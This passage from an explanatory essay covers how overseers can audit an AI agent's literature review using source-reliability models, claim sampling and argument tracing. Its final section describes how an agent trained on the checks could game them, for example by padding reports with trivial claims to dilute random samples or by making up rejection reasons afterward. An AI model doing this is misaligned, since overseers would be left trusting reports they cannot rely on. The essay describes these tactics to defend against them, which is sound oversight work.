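Updating trust this way can also reinforce an error. If the overseer had started with *p* = 0.05, the same report would have cut its estimate of the trial's reliability from 0.8 to 0.29, even though the trial's methods were the same. That is reasonable if the 5% rests on good evidence, but it lets a misinformed reader dismiss a good trial. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither this model nor its main rival solves the problem of learning whom to trust from reports one can't check.

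That rival model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, allows for sources that are systematically wrong, while an unreliable source in Bovens and Hartmann's model is random. The difference matters when a review swaps a trial's columns, because its figures then point in the opposite direction from the truth. No value of *r* describes that error, so the overseer has to find it by checking the figures against the trial.

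### Two sources that share data

A second favourable report can add strong evidence or none, depending on what it shares with the first. The table uses the same numbers as before and assumes both reports support the finding.

| Where the second report comes from | Probability of the finding |
|---|---|
| There is no second report | 0.79 |
| Another analysis of the same data | 0.79 |
| A trial with a 50% chance of sharing the first one's flaws | 0.87 |
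| An independent trial | 0.97 |

The calculation for the same-data row follows Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, which assumes that if two reports share an unreliable source, the same bias affects both. Bovens and Hartmann instead assumed that an unreliable shared source produces each report independently at random, which would raise the finding's probability to 0.88. Claveau and Grenier's assumption better suits the trials whose pills smelled of fish. If participants who noticed the smell forgot their stumbles, every paper based on their answers would have the same bias.

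Agreement on an exact figure needs particular care. *From Unreliable Sources* gives the example of two people who each guess a seven-digit code and name the same number. If they guessed independently, the match is almost conclusive evidence that the number is right, because it would rarely happen by chance. If two papers both report 118 falls among 500 people, the match is also unlikely to be chance, but the more likely explanation is that both papers describe the same 500 people.

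More varied evidence is not always stronger either. Suppose a review claims that a rare frog survives in a valley, where a surviving population would use about half the ponds. As before, the probability that the claim is true starts at 0.3. A laboratory with a reliability of 0.8 reports the frog's DNA in one pond. If a second, equally reliable laboratory reports it in the same pond, the probability that the frog survives rises to 0.95. If the second laboratory reports it in a different pond instead, the probability rises only to 0.91. The frog could be in the valley without using the other pond, so a positive report from there is more likely to be a mistake. Claveau and Grenier prove that such cases can occur even when the sources are probably reliable. When one finding would almost settle a question, an overseer may do better to seek independent confirmation of it than a different kind of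 evidence.

Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, tested whether people allow for sources' shared origins. They asked 100 people about a stock market crash, which participants on average thought 32% likely. When one economist predicted the crash with certainty, participants trusted that economist less. When two more economists agreed, trust in the first one recovered. After learning that all three economists had attended the same school, participants lowered both their trust and their estimate of the crash's likelihood, especially if the school had a bad reputation.

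The experiment shows that people adjust in the right direction, but not necessarily by the right amount. Madsen and colleagues also told participants about the school, whereas an overseer has to discover shared data by comparing the papers' authors, sites, dates and sample sizes.

### Averages, weakest links and profiles

Most overseers will give marks rather than calculate a probability for every claim, and they will then need a rule for combining the marks. The three invented reviews below have marks out of ten.

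| | Review X | Review Y | Review Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source quality | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Selection | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Citation fidelity | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Inferential quality | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 7.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Lowest mark | 2 | 7 | 3 |

Review X reports excellent trials of people with a deficiency but draws a conclusion about everybody over 70. Review Y is decent throughout. Review Z has a background chapter full of wrong footnotes, but the citations behind its conclusion are correct.

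Averaging the judgments ranks X above Y, even though X's conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence. People don't seem to average when they judge arguments. *Argument Content and Argument Source* reports two experiments in which people combined an argument's content and its source's reliability in a way closer to multiplication than addition.

A weakest-link rule uses the lowest mark as the verdict, so it catches X. Cochrane's RoB 2 tool applies such a rule to individual trials. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) explains that a trial's overall rating is the worst of its ratings in five areas, and that moderate concerns in several areas can add up to a high risk. But the rule treats Z almost as harshly as X. Higgins and colleagues reduce this problem by letting raters override the result with a written reason and telling them to count only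 problems likely to affect the conclusions a reader could draw from the study.

Another option is to multiply probabilities, as engineers have tried when arguing that aircraft or nuclear systems are safe. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims, each 95% certain, the product is about 60%. Adding up the ten 5% doubts instead puts confidence at 50% or more, even if the errors are related. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both methods, but *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) no longer recommends them for general use. Both give very low figures for any long argument and hardly reflect how the argument works. Confidence should fall when a conclusion needs ten claims to all be true, but rise when there are ten separate reasons for it.

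The remaining option is to keep the marks separate, as a profile. Medical researchers have moved toward this approach after long experience with total scores. *Quality of studies included* reports that in 1999 Jüni and colleagues found no significant association between such scores and the treatment effects that trials reported. A profile preserves information, but each mark in it still has to be informative. The same source describes a later analysis of 276 trials in which neither blinding nor the concealment of group assignments was associated with the treatment effect.

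A profile also leaves the decision open. A sensible compromise is to keep a separate profile for each main conclusion and apply the weakest-link rule only to faults that would change that conclusion. The overseer would then reject X's general claim but keep its result for people with a deficiency. The overseer would also accept Z's conclusion but send its background chapter back for correction.

### An audit of a 300-claim report

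Suppose a city's health department asks an AI agent how to prevent falls among older residents. The agent's report contains 300 claims and recommends three things: the supplement, weekly balance classes, and home visits to remove loose rugs and other hazards. (All the details are invented.)

The overseer first has a program look up every reference, test every link and search for retractions. The overseer then draws an argument graph for each recommendation to find the claims it depends on. Together, the recommendations depend on only 24 of the 300 claims. The overseer checks all 24 against their sources, reads the methods of the trials behind them, examines each inference and runs a new search for evidence against each recommendation. An AI checker could then audit these verdicts, and the overseer would reconsider only the disagreements, as DeepFact's specialists did.

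| Recommendation | Claims it needs | Problems, by kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement | 10 | Inference: every participant had a deficiency | Rely on it for people with a deficiency only |
| Balance classes | 8 | Citation fidelity: one footnote leads to the wrong trial, but the right one supports the claim. Selection: one small trial is missing, and adding it changes little | Rely on it after corrections |
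| Home visits | 6 | Two claims depend on a trial whose full text nobody can get | Unresolved |

Twenty of the 24 claims passed without difficulty. A single mark of 83% would have told the department nothing about which recommendation to follow.

The overseer then draws 60 of the other 276 claims at random and compares each with its source. Suppose all 60 pass. If 5% of the claims were faulty, the chance of drawing 60 sound ones would be about

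0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%.

A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so the overseer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5%. The formula assumes an unlimited number of claims. With only 276, the exact limit is 11 faulty claims, or 4%.

This limit holds only if the overseer notices every error in the sample. The specialists in DeepFact, working alone, missed at least 33 of 120 planted errors. An overseer who missed errors at that rate could conclude only that fewer than about 7% of the report's claims are faulty. Checkers also fail sound claims. If the overseer does so 2% of the time, a perfect report has only a 30% chance of passing all 60 checks, so each apparent error is worth rechecking before it counts against the report.

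A clean sample doesn't show whether the agent left anything out, because the overseer can sample only claims the agent wrote. If the agent missed a large trial of balance classes, checking all 300 claims would not reveal the omission. The overseer might find the trial through a fresh search, and could use capture-recapture to estimate how much else is missing. The 5% limit also doesn't mean that each recommendation has a 95% chance of being right. The overseer checks the 24 claims that matter first because one faulty claim can invalidate a recommendation.

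### When to leave a claim unresolved

The verdict on the home-visit recommendation is "unresolved" because the overseer found no error in it but could not check the trial it depends on. The recommendation might be correct. Calling it "supported" would give the agent credit for evidence nobody has examined, and calling it "false" would treat the trial's paywall as evidence against the recommendation.

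Zhang and colleagues handle this differently in their protocol for a person who questions an AI system about a claim. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed and rejects it by default if time runs out first, which protects against accepting false claims. For the department's immediate decision, "unresolved" has the same effect as rejection, since the department shouldn't spend money based on that recommendation yet. But the record should distinguish unresolved claims from refuted ones, because one email to the trial's authors might settle an unresolved claim, while a refuted one needs no more work.

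RoB 2 lets raters answer "no information", and Higgins and colleagues explain that the consequences depend on the question. If the question is about signs of a problem, missing information means there is no evidence of one. If it is about something trial reports normally include, such as how many participants dropped out, missing information is a reason for concern.

Unresolved claims in the random sample make the estimated error rate less certain. Suppose 57 of the 60 claims pass and three remain unresolved. If all three are sound, the upper limit on the error rate is about 5%, as before. If all three are faulty, it is about 12%. The overseer should report both figures instead of dropping the three claims, because claims with inaccessible sources may be faulty more often than average.

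A busy checker could overuse the "unresolved" verdict, much as army officers graded most of their reports B2. To prevent this, each unresolved claim should come with a reason and the step that would resolve it, such as "ask the library for the full text". An unresolved claim differs from one rated very low certainty under GRADE, where the reviewer has read the evidence and found it weak.

### Cost and false precision

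Even in this limited audit, comparing 84 claims with their sources takes 14 hours at ten minutes per sentence, the time that Hirsch and colleagues' graduate students needed. That doesn't include reading methods sections or running searches. Each human reviewer in the dental implant study spent about 14 hours on search and selection, so a careful audit could use up the time that the agent saved on searching, though not the time it saved on reading and writing.

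The overseer can reduce the work by auditing only what the decision requires. If the department has money only for balance classes, eight claims matter and the other recommendations can wait. The overseer can also start with the claim most likely to fail and stop if its failure settles the question. Checking more claims in the same time is a poor way to save effort. Zhang and colleagues point out that when total effort is fixed, every extra check leaves less for the others, which makes mistakes in each one more likely. For a low-stakes question, it may be reasonable to check the two or three most important claims and accept the remaining risk.

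Another objection is that the probability model gives exact answers from guesses. Nobody knows that *p* is 0.3 rather than 0.2. If *p* could be from 0.1 to 0.5 and *r* from 0.6 to 0.9, the conclusion's probability could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.87. An overseer who reports "76%" without that range misleads the reader.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss disasters involving both numerical and verbal estimates. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, although engineers had serious doubts about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, planners described the prospects as a "fair chance", which people understood differently. Avoiding numbers therefore doesn't remove vagueness. Samet's army captains also disagreed about the code E1.

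Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging first whether the argument is sound, then using numbers to see where the remaining doubt lies. The model works well for that purpose. The conclusion ranges from 0.55 to 0.83 when only *p* varies, and from 0.64 to 0.82 when only *r* varies. Background evidence on the supplement would therefore help this overseer slightly more than further scrutiny of the trial, even if these figures are slightly off.

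### Writers trained to pass the checks

Once overseers settle on a set of checks, AI developers can train their agents to pass them. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) describes the same problem in scientific peer review. Hullman examined 23 recent papers that link signals an AI system can detect to research quality. The signals include whether other researchers can replicate a result and whether the authors published their analysis plan before collecting data (preregistration).

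Hullman accepts automated checks for plagiarism, fake citations and missing materials, and calls these "integrity filtering", but objects to "epistemic filtering", in which a system uses detectable signals to decide which research is good. Replication, for example, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a result to be true. If a language model's training data included a test's questions, every rerun will reproduce the inflated score. A real effect may fail to replicate because the new experiment was too small.

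Preregistration is also a weaker safeguard than it appears. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 journal articles in which peer reviewers mentioned opening the preregistration for only 14% of the articles. So authors could get credit for having a plan without anyone checking whether they followed it.

When a measurable sign of quality is rewarded, people put more effort into the sign and less into what isn't measured, so Hullman thinks no automated reviewer can be immune to gaming. Having a human weigh the AI system's warnings isn't enough, because the warnings direct the human's attention and people often rely on them too heavily. Hullman wants developers to state what each signal is supposed to indicate, which decision it should inform, when it fails, how reviewers may misread it and how authors may adapt to it.

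The checks on an AI-written review need the same scrutiny. An agent could pass several of them without becoming more trustworthy.

| Check | How an agent could pass it | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Links open and titles match | Cite any real page on the topic | Read the passage that should support the claim |
| A random sample of claims is accurate | Pad the report with trivial, well-sourced claims | Check every claim that the conclusion needs |
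| The report labels its inferences | Leave the conclusion for the reader to draw | Write down that conclusion and check it |
| Every rejected paper has a reason | Make up the reasons afterwards | Take the record from the program's logs |

An agent can easily make faulty claims less likely to appear in a random sample by padding the report with trivial, correct ones. Suppose 15 of a report's 300 claims are faulty. A random sample of 60 has roughly a 3% chance of missing all 15. If the agent adds 300 claims as padding, that chance rises to about 20%, although the 15 faulty claims are still there. Padding doesn't affect the part of the audit that traces the claims the recommendations depend on, because it doesn't change which claims those are.

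In the probability model, training an agent on a check raises *a*, the chance that an unreliable source passes it. As *a* approaches 1, the overseer learns almost nothing from a pass. The overseer can slow this rise by choosing the sample only after the report arrives and by varying the checks between reports. Keeping some checks that an agent can't pass by changing its presentation also helps. An independent search for contrary trials is one such check, because an agent trained to withstand it would have to find those trials and deal with them. But that search is among the slowest checks, so developers who want a quick training signal are more likely to use the link tests and labels.
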